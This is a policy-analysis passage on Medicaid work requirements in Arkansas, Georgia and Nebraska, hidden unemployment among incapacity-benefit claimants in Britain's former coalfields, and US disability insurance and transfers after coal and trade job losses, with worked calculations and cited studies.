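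In a second survey in late 2019, Sommers and colleagues (2020) found that most of the coverage losses had reversed after the court ruling. They still found no gain in employment 18 months after the rule began. Among people aged 30 to 49 who had lost Medicaid in the previous year, half reported serious problems with medical debt, and 64 percent had delayed taking medicine because of cost.

Supporters of work requirements can reasonably object that Arkansas ran a clumsy program for less than a year. The 2025 law avoids some of that program's faults, because states must check their own data first and people who lose coverage can reapply as soon as they qualify.

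### Georgia since 2023

Georgia used a work requirement to limit who could get a new benefit, so no existing enrollees could lose coverage. The state had refused the Medicaid expansion, and in July 2023 it opened a smaller program, Pathways to Coverage, for adults with incomes up to the poverty line who could document 80 hours of qualifying activity a month before enrolling.

Georgia expected about 25,000 people to enroll in the first year and 64,000 eventually. It had enrolled 4,231 after a year and about 7,500 by May 2025. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that the state and federal governments had spent $54.2 million on administering the program, about twice the $26.1 million spent on medical care. Much of the administrative money went into computer systems, so the cost per person would fall if enrollment grew.

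Paperwork explains only part of the shortfall. Some poor Georgians don't work 80 hours a month, and the program began with no general exemption for parents or for people too ill to work. For a jobless adult, Pathways coverage works much like an in-work credit, because it depends on having a job or an approved substitute. Georgians below the poverty line can't get a marketplace subsidy instead.

### Nebraska in 2026

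Nebraska was the first state to enforce the 2025 law, which applies to about 70,000 adults there. The rules have covered new applicants since May 1 and renewals due on or after July 31. In Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026), the state's Medicaid director, Drew Gonshorowski, describes the rules as a chance to help members toward economic stability. According to *Nebraska begins Medicaid purge as work rules kick in*, from the trade publication Becker's, he said income and health data would let the state check 74 percent of people without extra paperwork.

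A state spokesperson called Nebraska's rollout "very successful" in Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026), noting that 86 percent of affected applicants had met the requirement or qualified for an exclusion and 93 percent of existing enrollees had kept their coverage. Through August, the state had denied 557 applications and removed 533 enrollees because of the requirement, by Nebraska Appleseed's count. If those 533 are the 7 percent who lost coverage, the state had processed roughly 7,600 renewals, about a ninth of the people subject to the rule.

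Joan Alker reports in *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2026) that 92 percent of the Nebraska enrollees who lost coverage had failed to provide requested information. That is about 490 people. The state removed around 40 others for other reasons. Some of the 490 may not have replied because they had no hours to report, so the figure doesn't prove that all of them were eligible.

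Of the people who kept coverage, 61 percent were exempt, mainly because they were parents or medically frail. Of the 2,449 people renewed because of a qualifying activity, 97 percent met the $580 income test. The state hasn't published how many of them it cleared without asking for documents, but the pattern suggests that automatic checks protect people with recorded wages much better than people who must show volunteer hours.

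Another 4,434 applicants were unable to enroll for "any other reason", and the Georgetown Center for Children and Families says it isn't clear whether that category includes people who failed to complete the paperwork. If it includes many of them, the reported 86 percent pass rate is too high.

CBS News reported in the spring that about 25,000 Nebraskans could lose coverage. If 7 percent of the 70,000 lost it over a year, the total would be 4,900, so early losses are well below that forecast, but they could rise when renewals become twice as frequent. Nebraska has also accepted people's own statements in place of documents, including for medical frailty. According to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* (2026), 29 of the 43 jurisdictions covered by the law want to do the same, but the federal agency that runs Medicaid requires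 more verification, a requirement the Center considers unlawful.

People can lose coverage because they don't know about an exemption, even if it is easy to claim. Eli McCreary, a 64-year-old in Omaha, had diabetes, lung disease and newly diagnosed kidney cancer when a hospital told him he was no longer insured. A call center worker said he hadn't met his work requirement. McCreary told Fortune he could hardly breathe or walk. He appears to be the kind of person the medical exemption was written for, but he canceled a scan and other tests before his coverage problem was resolved.

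Nebraska budgeted $8.2 million for contractors to carry out the work requirement and other Medicaid changes, or about $117 for each person subject to the requirement. The first data include only coverage decisions, so they don't show whether anyone found a job.

### Which states start in January

The law sets a January 1, 2027, deadline for the other expansion states, the District of Columbia, Georgia and Wisconsin. States outside this group, such as Mississippi, are unaffected. On November 13, 2026, the Trump administration offered the covered states the option to wait until July 2027 before removing people, as Galewitz reports in *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* (2026). States have until December 11 to decide whether to wait, so there was no final list in early December of those starting in January.

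The law also lets the federal government exempt states that are making a good-faith effort to comply, until the end of 2028 at the latest. Democrats plan to vote on repeal once they take control of Congress in January, but President Trump could veto the repeal.

Forecasts of coverage losses vary widely. The federal Medicaid agency expects 2.3 million people to lose Medicaid in 2027 and over 3 million a year after that, according to The Washington Times. The Urban Institute, a research group, projects losses of between 4.9 million and 10.1 million people in 2028.

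### The exception for high-unemployment counties

The law allows for places where jobs are scarce. A state can ask the federal government to excuse the residents of a county whose unemployment rate is at or above

the lower of 8 percent and 1.5 × the national unemployment rate

At November's national unemployment rate of 4.0 percent, the threshold is 6 percent, so a county with 9 percent unemployment would qualify, even though that rate is too low for a SNAP waiver.

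The federal government has already approved Nebraska's request for the exception in Dawson County, where a beef plant that had employed about 3,200 people shut in early 2026. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Tracking Nebraska Implementation of H.R. 1 Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* explains that the exception applies automatically to anyone who has lived in the county since February 1. Those residents don't have to prove that they lost a job. State officials told an advisory committee that the exception will last until the county's unemployment rate falls below the threshold, according to Nebraska DHHS's *Medicaid Advisory Committee DRAFT Meeting Minutes* (2026).

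#### When office jobs disappear across twelve counties

Suppose twelve counties each have a labor force of 50,000 and an unemployment rate of 4 percent, or 2,000 people. Insurers and banks then replace office staff with software, and 900 people in each county lose their jobs, which raises each county's rate to 5.8 percent. Together the counties have lost 10,800 jobs, but none has reached the 6 percent rate at which its residents could be excused from the work requirement. If a factory in one county had laid off 1,000 people instead, that county would have reached 6 percent and all its residents could have been excused.

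A second problem arises when job losses are nationwide, because the threshold rises with national unemployment until it reaches 8 percent. If unemployment went from 4 to 7 percent in every county, about 5 million more people would be out of work and no county would qualify for the exception. Once the national rate passed 8 percent, the exception would cover every county at or above the average.

Real job losses would be spread less evenly than this, so some counties would reach the threshold earlier. But the test measures local unemployment, and a displaced bookkeeper may have no realistic job prospects even in a county with plenty of nursing vacancies. The unemployment rate also excludes graduates who give up looking for work. An exception based on occupation would reach more of these people, but it would also require them to prove their previous occupation.

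### The argument for reciprocity

Many supporters see work requirements mainly as a matter of fairness. Nebraska's governor, Jim Pillen, called the requirement "a hand up, not a handout", according to Nebraska Public Media's *As Medicaid work requirements go into effect Friday*. Working taxpayers, including many with modest wages, help pay for Medicaid, and it seems reasonable to ask adults who can contribute to do something in return.

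In a February 2025 poll by KFF, a health policy research organization, 62 percent of Americans supported a Medicaid work requirement, but opinion seemed to depend heavily on whom people imagined losing coverage. Support fell to about a third when people heard that most recipients already work and that many could lose coverage over paperwork. It rose to more than three-quarters when they heard that the rule could reserve Medicaid for groups such as disabled people and poor children.

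The philosopher Stuart White argues in *The Civic Minimum* (2003) that people who share in what others produce owe a reasonable contribution in return, provided that society gives them a fair opportunity to make one. A shortage of jobs weakens that obligation but doesn't necessarily end it. A defender of the Medicaid rule could fairly reply that volunteering and study keep the opportunity open, where places exist and the person can reach them.

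What happened in Arkansas is harder to defend on grounds of reciprocity. By the supporters' own standard, a worker who did the 80 hours but lost Medicaid for not reporting them should have kept it, because that worker had already contributed.

Supporters also expect the requirement to raise employment. Nebraska's health department chief, Steve Corsi, said it would help small businesses that need workers (*Gov. Pillen, Dr. Oz Announce Nebraska is First in the Nation*, Alliance Times-Herald). The best evidence for this comes from Tennessee, which removed about 170,000 adults from Medicaid in 2005. Garthwaite, Gross and Notowidigdo (2014) found that employment then rose sharply, apparently because people took jobs to get insurance. But Baicker, Finkelstein and colleagues (2014) studied Oregon, which gave out Medicaid places by lottery in 2008, and found that coverage had no significant effect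 on employment.

Tennessee's experience depended on employers who were hiring and offering insurance. ABC News (2026) cites a KFF estimate that about two-thirds of Nebraska's non-elderly, non-disabled adults on Medicaid already work or attend school, and many of the rest are ill or caring for someone. Gray and colleagues' results for SNAP's time limit also suggest that any gain in employment would be small.

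The clearest result so far is lower enrollment, which is also the main source of the federal savings. Supporters told Tradeoffs that the requirement will save the federal government $325 billion over ten years. Most of that saving would disappear if every enrollee complied and kept coverage. It could come from people who find jobs with insurance, but the evidence from Arkansas suggests that much of it would come from people who become uninsured. Their share would probably be larger if there were fewer job openings.

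## Incapacity benefits in Britain's former coalfields

British governments long paid jobless people with health problems an incapacity benefit that did not require them to look for work, much as Medicaid's work requirement exempts people who are too ill to work. When the coal mines closed in the 1980s and 1990s, this benefit became the main income of many men who could not find another job. It paid them for longer than US unemployment insurance would have, but it also removed them from the unemployment figures and often permanently from the labor market.

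### The closures and the unemployment count

The British coal industry still employed 237,000 people in 1980. In 1985 the miners lost a year-long strike against pit closures, and almost the whole industry then disappeared. The last large deep mine closed in December 2015 (Fothergill, Gore and Leather, *The State of the Coalfields 2024*, a report for the Coalfields Regeneration Trust). Many pit villages had grown up around a single mine and had few other employers.

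Recorded unemployment hardly changed. Times Higher Education's *King Coal is an unhealthy soul* (1995) reported that fewer people in the coalfields were on unemployment benefits than ten years earlier. The official rate in pit villages was 10 to 15 percent, but Steve Fothergill and Christina Beatty of Sheffield Hallam University estimated that the real rate for men could be 30 percent.

They had worked out where the missing men went by drawing up "labor market accounts" for the coalfields, mainly from census data. In outline, the account for men in one district is

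rise in recorded unemployment = coal jobs lost + growth in the local workforce − net migration out − extra commuting out − new jobs in other industries − places on government training schemes − men who stopped looking for work

Suppose a mine with 1,000 workers closes in a district where the number of working-age men would otherwise have stayed the same. Over ten years, 200 more men leave than arrive, 100 more commute to jobs elsewhere, other local employers add 250 jobs for men, and 400 men stop looking for work. These changes account for 950 of the lost jobs, so recorded unemployment rises by only 50.

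The numbers in that example are invented, but the real labour-market accounts had the same pattern. In *Labour market adjustment in areas of chronic industrial decline*, Beatty and Fothergill (1996) found that registered unemployment had not risen despite the loss of nearly all the coal jobs, and that much male unemployment was hidden. In *Geographical Variation in the Labour-Market Adjustment Process*, Beatty, Fothergill and Lawless (1997) compared districts and found that job losses had a similar effect on recorded unemployment almost everywhere, while migration, commuting and withdrawal from the workforce differed much more. Official figures therefore understated the difference between the worst districts and the rest.

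Beatty, Fothergill and Powell (2007), in *Twenty years on*, extended the accounts to 2004 and found that men's employment had recovered strongly but had not yet made up for all the lost coal jobs. By 2004, a man who was 45 when his pit closed in 1985 had almost reached pension age.

### Why miners claimed incapacity benefit

A miner who lost his job in 1990 with £20,000 in redundancy pay could draw unemployment benefit for a year. After that he could apply only for Income Support, a means-tested benefit that paid nothing to people with more than £8,000 in savings. A wife's wages could also disqualify him. Invalidity Benefit, as the main incapacity benefit was then called, depended on his past National Insurance contributions. It had no savings limit and could last until he reached pension age, as long as doctors kept certifying him unfit for work.

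In 1995–96 the long-term rate of Incapacity Benefit, which had just replaced Invalidity Benefit, was also higher than unemployment benefit, at £58.85 a week compared with £46.45. People claiming Incapacity Benefit did not have to prove that they were applying for work, which mattered in villages with few jobs.

Officials also had a reason to prefer incapacity benefits. A person could not claim unemployment and incapacity benefits at the same time, so each man who switched lowered the politically embarrassing unemployment count. *The persistence of hidden unemployment among incapacity claimants* (Beatty and Fothergill, 2023) reports that jobcentre staff seem to have encouraged such moves for a while in the late 1980s. From the 1990s on, governments tried to reduce the number of incapacity claimants.

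Stricter rules for the unemployed sometimes moved people onto incapacity benefits instead of into work. Jobseeker's Allowance, introduced in October 1996, imposed tougher job search requirements. The economist Barbara Petrongolo (2009) used social security records to compare people who became unemployed just after the change with people who became unemployed six months earlier. The later group was 2.5 to 3 percent more likely to move onto incapacity benefits and 4 to 5 percent less likely to have any earnings in the following year.

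These incentives help explain why jobless people chose one benefit over another, but not why so many were jobless. The number of people on incapacity benefits in Great Britain rose from about 750,000 at the end of the 1970s to about 2.5 million in the early 2000s. Over that period, the payments did not become more generous in real terms, and the population's general health improved.

The Sheffield Hallam researchers attribute the rise to a queue for jobs, in which employers prefer healthy applicants. When there is plenty of work, a man with a bad back or mild depression can usually get a job, but when work is scarce he goes to the back of the queue. A fit ex-miner may take a job that would otherwise have gone to someone in worse health, who then claims incapacity benefit without ever having worked in a mine. In the coalfields, competition for jobs eventually pushed women onto the benefit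 as well.

### How to estimate hidden unemployment

Some people on incapacity benefits could not work in any economy. To estimate how many of the others would have had jobs under full employment, researchers need the claim rate where jobs are plentiful. *The Real Level of Unemployment 2022* (Beatty, Fothergill and colleagues, 2022) uses as the benchmark seven prosperous counties in southern England, including Surrey and Oxfordshire, where about 3.8 percent of working-age adults were on incapacity benefits in 2021.

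People in poorer districts tend to be less healthy, so some of them would claim more often even if jobs were plentiful. The researchers adjusted for this with each district's death rate, corrected for the ages of its residents. They assumed that a district with a death rate 20 percent higher than southern England's would also have 20 percent more incapacity claims at full employment. Any claims above that level count as hidden unemployment:

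hidden unemployment rate = local claim rate − 3.8% × (local death rate ÷ southern death rate)

They chose death rates over surveys of self-reported health, since people on incapacity benefit may describe themselves as sick partly because they receive it.

#### Blaenau Gwent

Blaenau Gwent, a former coal and steel district in South Wales, had the highest claim rate in Britain, at 13.3 percent of working-age adults. The published estimates imply a death rate about 1.42 times southern England's. The expected claim rate is therefore 3.8 × 1.42 = 5.4 percent, which leaves a hidden unemployment rate of 13.3 − 5.4 = 7.9 percent, or about 3,500 people.

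Another 1,890 people, or 4.3 percent, were on unemployment benefits. Adding the two groups gives a "real" unemployment rate of 12.2 percent of all working-age adults, about two-thirds of it hidden. The rate would be higher as a share of the labor force, the usual basis.

Beatty and colleagues estimated that 790,000 of the 2.57 million people on incapacity benefits in Great Britain were hidden unemployed. The other claimants, almost 1.8 million people, would have stayed on the benefits even with full employment everywhere. The hidden unemployed made up 42 percent of claimants in the districts with the highest real unemployment and 14 percent in those with the lowest.

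The estimate depends heavily on the health adjustment. If disabling illness in Blaenau Gwent were twice as common as in southern England, instead of 42 percent more common, the expected claim rate would be 7.6 percent and the number of hidden unemployed would fall to about 2,500. The adjustment also does not account for the ages of a district's workers. Older people claim more often, so the method probably overstates hidden unemployment in aging seaside towns and understates it in London.

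The method needs a region with full employment for comparison, so it would also become less reliable if AI eliminated office jobs in Surrey and Oxfordshire. If the claim rate there rose from 3.8 to 5 percent, Blaenau Gwent's estimated hidden unemployment would fall from 7.9 to 6.2 percent without anyone in Blaenau Gwent finding a job.

### Damage from mining or lack of work?

Many claimants might have left work early even if the pits had stayed open, because mining is bad for people's health. Miners suffered from lung disease, damaged knees and nerve damage caused by vibrating tools. These conditions can disable a man for decades before they shorten his life, so death rates may miss much of the harm.

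This was certainly true of some of them. But an earlier version of the method allowed for much of the damage by using the share of people in each district who reported permanent sickness in the 1981 census, before most of the closures. In 2017 the two versions' national estimates differed by only 35,000 people, or about 4 percent. The 1981 figures are not conclusive, since some men with damaged lungs were still working that year.

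Later claims are harder to attribute to mining. Almost all the former miners have now reached pension age, but 11.3 percent of working-age adults in the coalfields were on incapacity benefits in September 2023, compared with 8.1 percent nationally. Claims are also high in seaside towns that never had a mine, such as Blackpool.

Fothergill and colleagues studied four pit villages in detail. Three were surrounded by towns that had also lost their pits. The fourth, Aylesham, was in the small Kent coalfield, where neighboring towns still had other jobs.

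| | Grimethorpe, Yorkshire | Easington, Durham | Maerdy, South Wales | Aylesham, Kent | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine closed | 1993 | 1991 | 1990 | 1987 | |
| Employment rate | 65% | 68% | 53% | 76% | 71% |
| Unemployment rate | 5% | 6% | 9% | 5% | 6% |
| Outside the workforce because of long-term sickness or disability | 13% | 12% | 18% | 6% | 5% |
| On any out-of-work benefit | 23% | 27% | 38% | 14% | 13% |

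Aylesham has about half as many working-age people out of the workforce through sickness as Grimethorpe, and about a third as many as Maerdy. If damage to health from mining were the main cause, Aylesham's figure should be closer to those of the other three. The comparison covers only four villages, and healthier people may have moved to Kent. Still, it fits the national pattern, in which claims are highest where jobs are scarce.

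This evidence cannot show which individuals would be working in a better labor market. A person can be both ill and unemployed, and long unemployment can damage health. If long unemployment raises local death rates, the method treats the extra illness as a reason for people not to work and so underestimates hidden unemployment. The Sheffield Hallam researchers stress that the claims are legitimate, the illnesses are real, and most of the hidden unemployed have given up looking for work.

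### Tighter tests

In 1995 the government moved the decision about fitness for work from claimants' own doctors to doctors working for the state. In 2006 it pledged to take a million people off incapacity benefits. In 2008 it introduced Employment and Support Allowance for new claimants, with a stricter test called the Work Capability Assessment. Assessors give points for difficulty with activities such as walking, using the hands or coping with change. Claimants with too few points have to look for work. The rest join either a group that must prepare for work or a "support group" with no such duty.

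The case for reform was reasonable, because many people had spent years on the old benefit without anyone offering to help them back to work, and the longer they were out of work, the less likely employers were to hire them. The Pathways to Work program, which began in 2003, gave new claimants in some areas regular interviews, help with managing their condition, and an extra £40 a week if they took a low-paid job. Bewley, Dorsett and Haile (2007) estimated that it raised employment by about 7 percentage points after 18 months. Later evaluations found that it had little effect when the government extended it to the rest of the country.

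Between 2010 and 2013, officials applied the stricter assessment to about a million existing claimants in England. A team led by Ben Barr at the University of Liverpool found in 2015 that this had moved people with mental health problems from inactivity into unemployment but had not significantly increased employment.

In a second study, Barr and colleagues (2016) compared 149 English local authorities that had reassessed people at different rates. Every 10,000 reassessments were associated with about 6 additional suicides (95 percent interval, 2 to 9), 2,700 more people reporting mental health problems, and 7,020 more antidepressant prescriptions. In total, this amounts to roughly 590 additional suicides. The study controlled for local economic conditions, but it used data for whole areas, which can't prove that the people who died had been reassessed. Poorer areas also had more claimants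 to reassess and were hit harder by public spending cuts in those years. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the finding is serious enough that any government planning mass reassessments should test for harm first.

Claims fell much less than ministers had planned. The national total declined from a peak of over 2.7 million in the early 2000s to about 2.3 million before the pandemic, partly because former miners reached pension age. Many people whom assessors had found fit for work won their appeals, and a growing share of claimants qualified for the support group. Hidden unemployment fell from an estimated 1.15 million in 2002 to 760,000 in 2017 and was slightly higher in 2022, though the estimation method changed over that period.

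The reforms also made help depend more on a claimant's household finances. In 2012 the government limited the contributory version of Employment and Support Allowance to one year, except for people in the support group. The means-tested version is now being replaced by Universal Credit, which has a £16,000 savings limit. A worker laid off today with £20,000 in redundancy pay and a moderately bad back could get a contributory benefit for a year at most, while a miner in 1990 could have kept his until pension age.

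Beatty and colleagues think governments have focused too much on claimants and too little on employers, who they say have been too ready to discard workers in poor health. They favor doing more to keep people from losing their jobs, an approach that Dutch governments took much further.

### Claims since 2019

Great Britain had just under 2.4 million people on incapacity benefits at the start of 2020. By September 2023, about 3.3 million people were claiming, or 8.1 percent of working-age adults. The later count includes some groups missing from the earlier one, so the true increase is smaller than these totals suggest, but still large. Unemployment was low for most of the period and claims rose across the country, so local job shortages are unlikely to be the main cause.

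Roberts and Taylor (2021), in *New Evidence on Disability Benefit Claims in Britain*, report that problems with backs, joints and muscles were the main reason for incapacity benefit claims in the 1980s and 1990s. By 2016 these problems accounted for 14 percent of claimants, while mental and behavioral disorders accounted for 42 percent. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI are unlikely to have a miner's injuries, but some would have anxiety or depression, and long unemployment would make both more common. A health-related benefit could therefore become a substitute for unemployment support for them too.

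The financial incentive to claim incapacity benefits has also grown. In 2025–26, a single adult aged 25 or over got about £400 a month in basic Universal Credit. Someone assessed as unable to work or prepare for work got another £423, which more than doubled the total. In 1995–96, long-term Incapacity Benefit was only 27 percent higher than unemployment benefit.

The Universal Credit Act 2025 set a lower health payment of about £217 a month for most people who start claiming it from April 2026. People already receiving the payment keep the higher rate, as do new claimants with severe lifelong conditions or a terminal illness. The act also raises the basic allowance faster than prices. Supporters argue that a smaller gap between benefits with and without the health payment gives people less reason to prove that they can't work and less to lose by trying a job. But new claimants on the lower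 rate who are ill and have no realistic chance of a job get less income.

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is a separate benefit that helps disabled people with extra living costs. It is not means-tested, and people can receive it whether or not they work. New Economy Brief's *The Timms Review* (2026) puts the number of claimants in England and Wales at 4.1 million, about a third of whom get the maximum of £194.60 a week. For a disabled worker whose savings or partner's wage rule out Universal Credit, PIP may be the only lasting payment available.

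On November 24, 2026, a government review led by the minister Stephen Timms and disabled co-chairs recommended replacing Personal Independence Payment (PIP). According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Timms Review recommends overhaul of disability benefits system* (2026), the new benefit would still pay cash, but the assessment would be based on each person's actual costs and needs. The government immediately accepted two recommendations: a fast track for people with severe, well-documented conditions and fewer repeat reviews for people unlikely to improve. It plans to publish detailed proposals in the new year. The review's remit did not cover spending on PIP, as Gopal (2026) notes in *The future of Personal Independence Payments*, so ministers could still look for savings.

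In March 2025 the government proposed to scrap the Work Capability Assessment and use the assessment for Personal Independence Payment (PIP) to decide who gets Universal Credit's health payment. But PIP is meant to help with the extra costs of disability, and those costs are a poor guide to whether someone can get a job. A warehouse worker with a damaged back may have few extra expenses but still be unable to find an employer willing to hire him.

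### The coalfields today

About 5.75 million people live in the former coalfields. The number of jobs there grew by 220,000 between 2012 and 2022, although perhaps 40,000 to 50,000 of these came from a change in tax rules that turned some self-employed people into employees. The increase is larger than the number of coal jobs lost since the strike. But the workforce has grown too, and in 2022 there were 57 jobs for every 100 working-age residents, compared with 75 nationally. Many residents commute to nearby cities.

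Warehouses supplied more than a quarter of the new jobs. They now employ about 176,000 people in the coalfields, nearly as many as the coal industry did just before the strike. Fothergill and colleagues saw little sign that automation was reducing the number. The work is often physically hard, with irregular shifts, so it is poorly suited to someone on incapacity benefit. Many employers have hired young migrants instead. South Wales, where the need is greatest, had slightly fewer warehouse jobs in 2022 than in 2012.

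In 2023 one in six working-age adults in the coalfields, about 590,000 people, received an out-of-work benefit. Excluding students, the employment rate was 77.4 percent, compared with 80.2 percent nationally. Yet the official unemployment rate was 3.7 percent, a little below the national 3.8 percent. A US county with the same figures would not come close to qualifying for a SNAP waiver or for the Medicaid exception for areas with high unemployment.

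## Disability insurance and other transfers in US coal and factory regions

Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI) is the US benefit most like the one that supported Britain's former miners. It pays people who are too ill to work, regardless of their savings or their spouse's income, and can last until retirement age. About 7.2 million disabled workers received it at the end of 2024. Payments grew in coal counties and factory towns when jobs disappeared, but they replaced only a small part of the lost wages.

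### Who qualifies

SSDI is a contributory benefit. Most applicants aged 31 or over need 20 work credits from the last 40 calendar quarters, plus a minimum lifetime total. In 2026 each $1,890 of wages earns one credit, up to four a year, so a worker who earns $7,560 gets all four. Younger workers need fewer credits, and someone under 24 needs six from the previous three years.

The applicant must also have a medical condition that will probably last at least a year or end in death, and that prevents "substantial gainful activity". In 2026 that means earning more than $1,690 a month. Examiners at a state agency work through five questions:

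1. Does the applicant earn more than the limit?
2. Is the condition severe?
3. Is it on the official list of disabling conditions? If so, the applicant qualifies.
4. If not, could the applicant still do a job they held in the past five years?
5. If not, could they do any other job that exists in significant numbers in the national economy?

Examiners consider age, education and skills only at the last step. A 55-year-old laborer who left school early and can now do only light work usually qualifies, while a 45-year-old with the same limitations usually does not. By law, examiners must ignore whether there are vacancies nearby and whether anyone would hire the applicant.

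Payments start after five full months of disability, and Medicare, the public health insurance for older and disabled people, starts two years after that. The Social Security Administration turns down most first applications. Rejected applicants can ask for a second review, then ask for a hearing before a judge, and finally take the case to federal court. The first decision took more than seven months on average in 2024, longer than unemployment benefits last in an ordinary year.

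The payment depends on average past earnings, adjusted for the growth of wages nationally. For people who become eligible in 2026, the monthly benefit is

0.90 × first $1,286 of average monthly earnings + 0.32 × earnings from $1,286 to $7,749 + 0.15 × earnings above that

A worker who averaged $3,200 a month gets about $1,770 a month in disability insurance, or 55 percent of past earnings, and can earn $800 a month part-time and keep the whole benefit. But a job that pays $2,000 a month ends the benefit after a nine-month trial and a short grace period. After payroll tax, the worker would keep $1,847, which is $77 more than the benefit, so the participation tax rate is 96 percent before income tax.

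### When coverage lapses

Suppose a worker has a steady job until the end of December 2026 and never finds another. At the end of 2031, the worker still has credits for 20 of the last 40 quarters, the minimum for SSDI coverage. One quarter later the count falls to 19 and coverage ends. The worker can claim SSDI for a disabling illness that begins in 2030 but not for one that begins in 2033, even after decades of paying payroll tax. A person can apply after coverage has lapsed, but has to prove that the disability began before then.

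This makes SSDI much better suited to falling pay than to permanent joblessness. Someone whose pay has dropped to $800 a month still earns four credits a year and stays insured indefinitely, while a graduate who never finds a job never becomes insured.

People without enough credits can apply for Supplemental Security Income (SSI), which uses the same medical test but is means-tested. It pays a single person with no other income up to $994 a month in 2026 and usually brings Medicaid with it. The savings limit is $2,000 for one person and $3,000 for a couple, and has not changed since 1989. A home and one car don't count, but most retirement savings the person could cash in do. The laid-off worker with $10,000 in savings and $2,500 of monthly expenses would take a little over three months to spend down to the limit. A spouse's wages can also rule out SSI.

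A jobless adult without children can receive far more in benefits if officially classified as disabled. In Mississippi, such an adult who is not classified as disabled can get as little as $918 in food aid over three years. On SSI, the same person would receive almost $36,000 over that time at the 2026 rate.

### Coal counties in the boom and the bust

Disability rolls respond to the local job market, even though examiners have to ignore it, mostly because job losses change who applies. An applicant generally has to stop earning more than $1,690 a month, perhaps for a year or longer, with no guarantee of success. A miner with a bad back who earns $40,000 a year would have to give up that income to apply, but after the mine closes, the same miner has no wages to lose by applying.

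Coal prices jumped after the 1973 oil embargo, bringing well-paid jobs to coal counties in Kentucky, Ohio, Pennsylvania and West Virginia, and fell in the 1980s. Black, Daniel and Sanders (2002), in *The Impact of Economic Conditions on Participation in Disability Programs*, used this cycle to measure how disability payments respond to local earnings. They relied on the changes in earnings caused by the price of coal, which affected counties according to how much coal they had. Simply comparing each county's earnings with its disability payments would have been misleading, because widespread illness also lowers earnings.

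"The Impact of Economic Conditions on Participation in Disability Programs ..." estimates that a 10 percent fall in local earnings raised Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI) payments by 3 to 4 percent, an elasticity of −0.3 to −0.4. For Supplemental Security Income (SSI), the elasticity was −0.4 to −0.7. Payments responded much more strongly to lasting changes in earnings than to temporary ones. That makes sense if applying takes a lot of time and effort, because few people would go through the process if they expected the mine to reopen within months.

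A response of this size can bring a disability office many more applicants but replace little of a county's lost income. Suppose a county has $1 billion in yearly earnings and receives $30 million from SSDI. If earnings fall by 10 percent, residents lose $100 million in wages, and SSDI payments rise by between $0.9 million and $1.2 million, about 1 percent of the loss.

### Easier screening and lower wages

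The coal studies show that a bad labor market increases claims, but how much also depends on the rules. In the early 1980s the government reviewed people already on SSDI and removed hundreds of thousands of them. After a public backlash, Congress passed a law in 1984 that made examiners give more weight to pain, mental illness and combinations of milder conditions. Back pain and depression are harder to verify than a heart attack, and many people who have them can work if the job suits them.

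David Autor and Mark Duggan (2003) compared how workers in different states responded to falling demand for labor before and after that change. They estimated that easier screening, weaker demand for less-educated workers and higher replacement rates together doubled the rate at which displaced high school dropouts left the labor force. This lowered the measured US unemployment rate by about half a percentage point.

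Nobody planned the rise in replacement rates. The benefit formula adjusts both past earnings and its dollar thresholds for growth in average wages. When pay at the bottom grows more slowly than the average, a low-paid worker's adjusted past wages exceed what that worker can earn now, and a larger share of them is replaced at the 90 percent rate. If the worker who averaged $3,200 can now find only a job that pays $2,000, the $1,770 benefit equals 88 percent of the new wage, compared with 55 percent of the old one.

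Autor and Duggan (2006) also wrote that more women were insured because more of them had jobs. They argued that the aging of the baby boom generation had played only a small role in the growth of the disability rolls until then, but later writers disagreed.

### Import competition from China

Factory regions went through a similar decline after 1990, when imports from China grew quickly. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, each roughly one local labor market. They measured a zone's exposure by the growth in Chinese imports per worker in its main industries. An area that made furniture was much more exposed than one that made aircraft. To separate China's growing capacity from changes in American demand, they used how quickly the same imports grew in eight other rich countries.

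For each additional $1,000 of imports per worker, the share of working-age people with a job fell by about 0.8 percentage points. Imports per worker rose by an average of $1,140 in the 1990s and $1,840 between 2000 and 2007. People without any college education lost jobs at nearly three times the rate of people with some. About three-quarters of the fall in employment came from people leaving the labor force, and the rest from higher unemployment. Among people aged 50 to 64, those leaving the labor force accounted for 84 percent of the fall.

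Average weekly wages outside manufacturing fell by about 0.8 percent, probably because laid-off factory workers competed for other jobs and had less to spend in local shops. Manufacturing wages did not fall detectably, perhaps because the least productive workers were laid off first.

The number of SSDI recipients rose by about one for every ten jobs lost. Autor and colleagues say that about one in ten displaced workers obtained the benefit, but they didn't follow individuals. As in the British coalfields, some of the new recipients may never have worked in the industry that shrank.

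#### How much of the lost pay came back

For the same $1,000 of exposure, yearly household wage income fell by $549 per working-age adult, while government transfers rose by $58 per resident. The table breaks down the $58.

| Type of payment | Increase per resident, per year | Increase relative to earlier payments |
|---|---|---|
| Medical benefits, mainly Medicare and Medicaid | $18.27 | 0.5% |
| Social Security retirement benefits | $10.00 | 0.7% |
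| SSDI | $8.40 | 2.0% |
| SSI, TANF and food stamps | $7.20 | 3.1% |
| Education and training aid | $3.71 | 2.8% |
| Unemployment insurance | $3.42 | 3.5% |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | $0.23 | 15.5% |
| Other | $6.50 | |
| **All transfers** | **$57.73** | **1.0%** |

Transfers replaced roughly 16 percent of the lost wages when both amounts are measured per working-age adult. The $549 wage loss comes from household surveys and is already an average over people aged 16 to 64, but the $58 in transfers comes from regional accounts and is an average over all residents, including children and retired people. About 65 percent of Americans were of working age, so $58 per resident is about $89 per working-age adult. Dividing $58 by $549 without this adjustment gives 11 percent, which is too low. The adjusted share also drops to about 11 percent if medical benefits, which mostly go to doctors and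 hospitals, are excluded.

Dividing by workers instead gives $113, which is also the wrong number to compare with $549 because only about 70 percent of working-age adults had jobs.

SSDI alone replaced between 2 and 3 percent of the lost wages, but it brought in more than twice as much as unemployment insurance and 36 times as much as Trade Adjustment Assistance, the program meant for these workers. This is partly because the study measures changes over a decade. A worker laid off in 2002 would have used up unemployment benefits long before 2007 but could still be on SSDI. The estimates for medical benefits, unemployment insurance and Trade Adjustment Assistance are imprecise.

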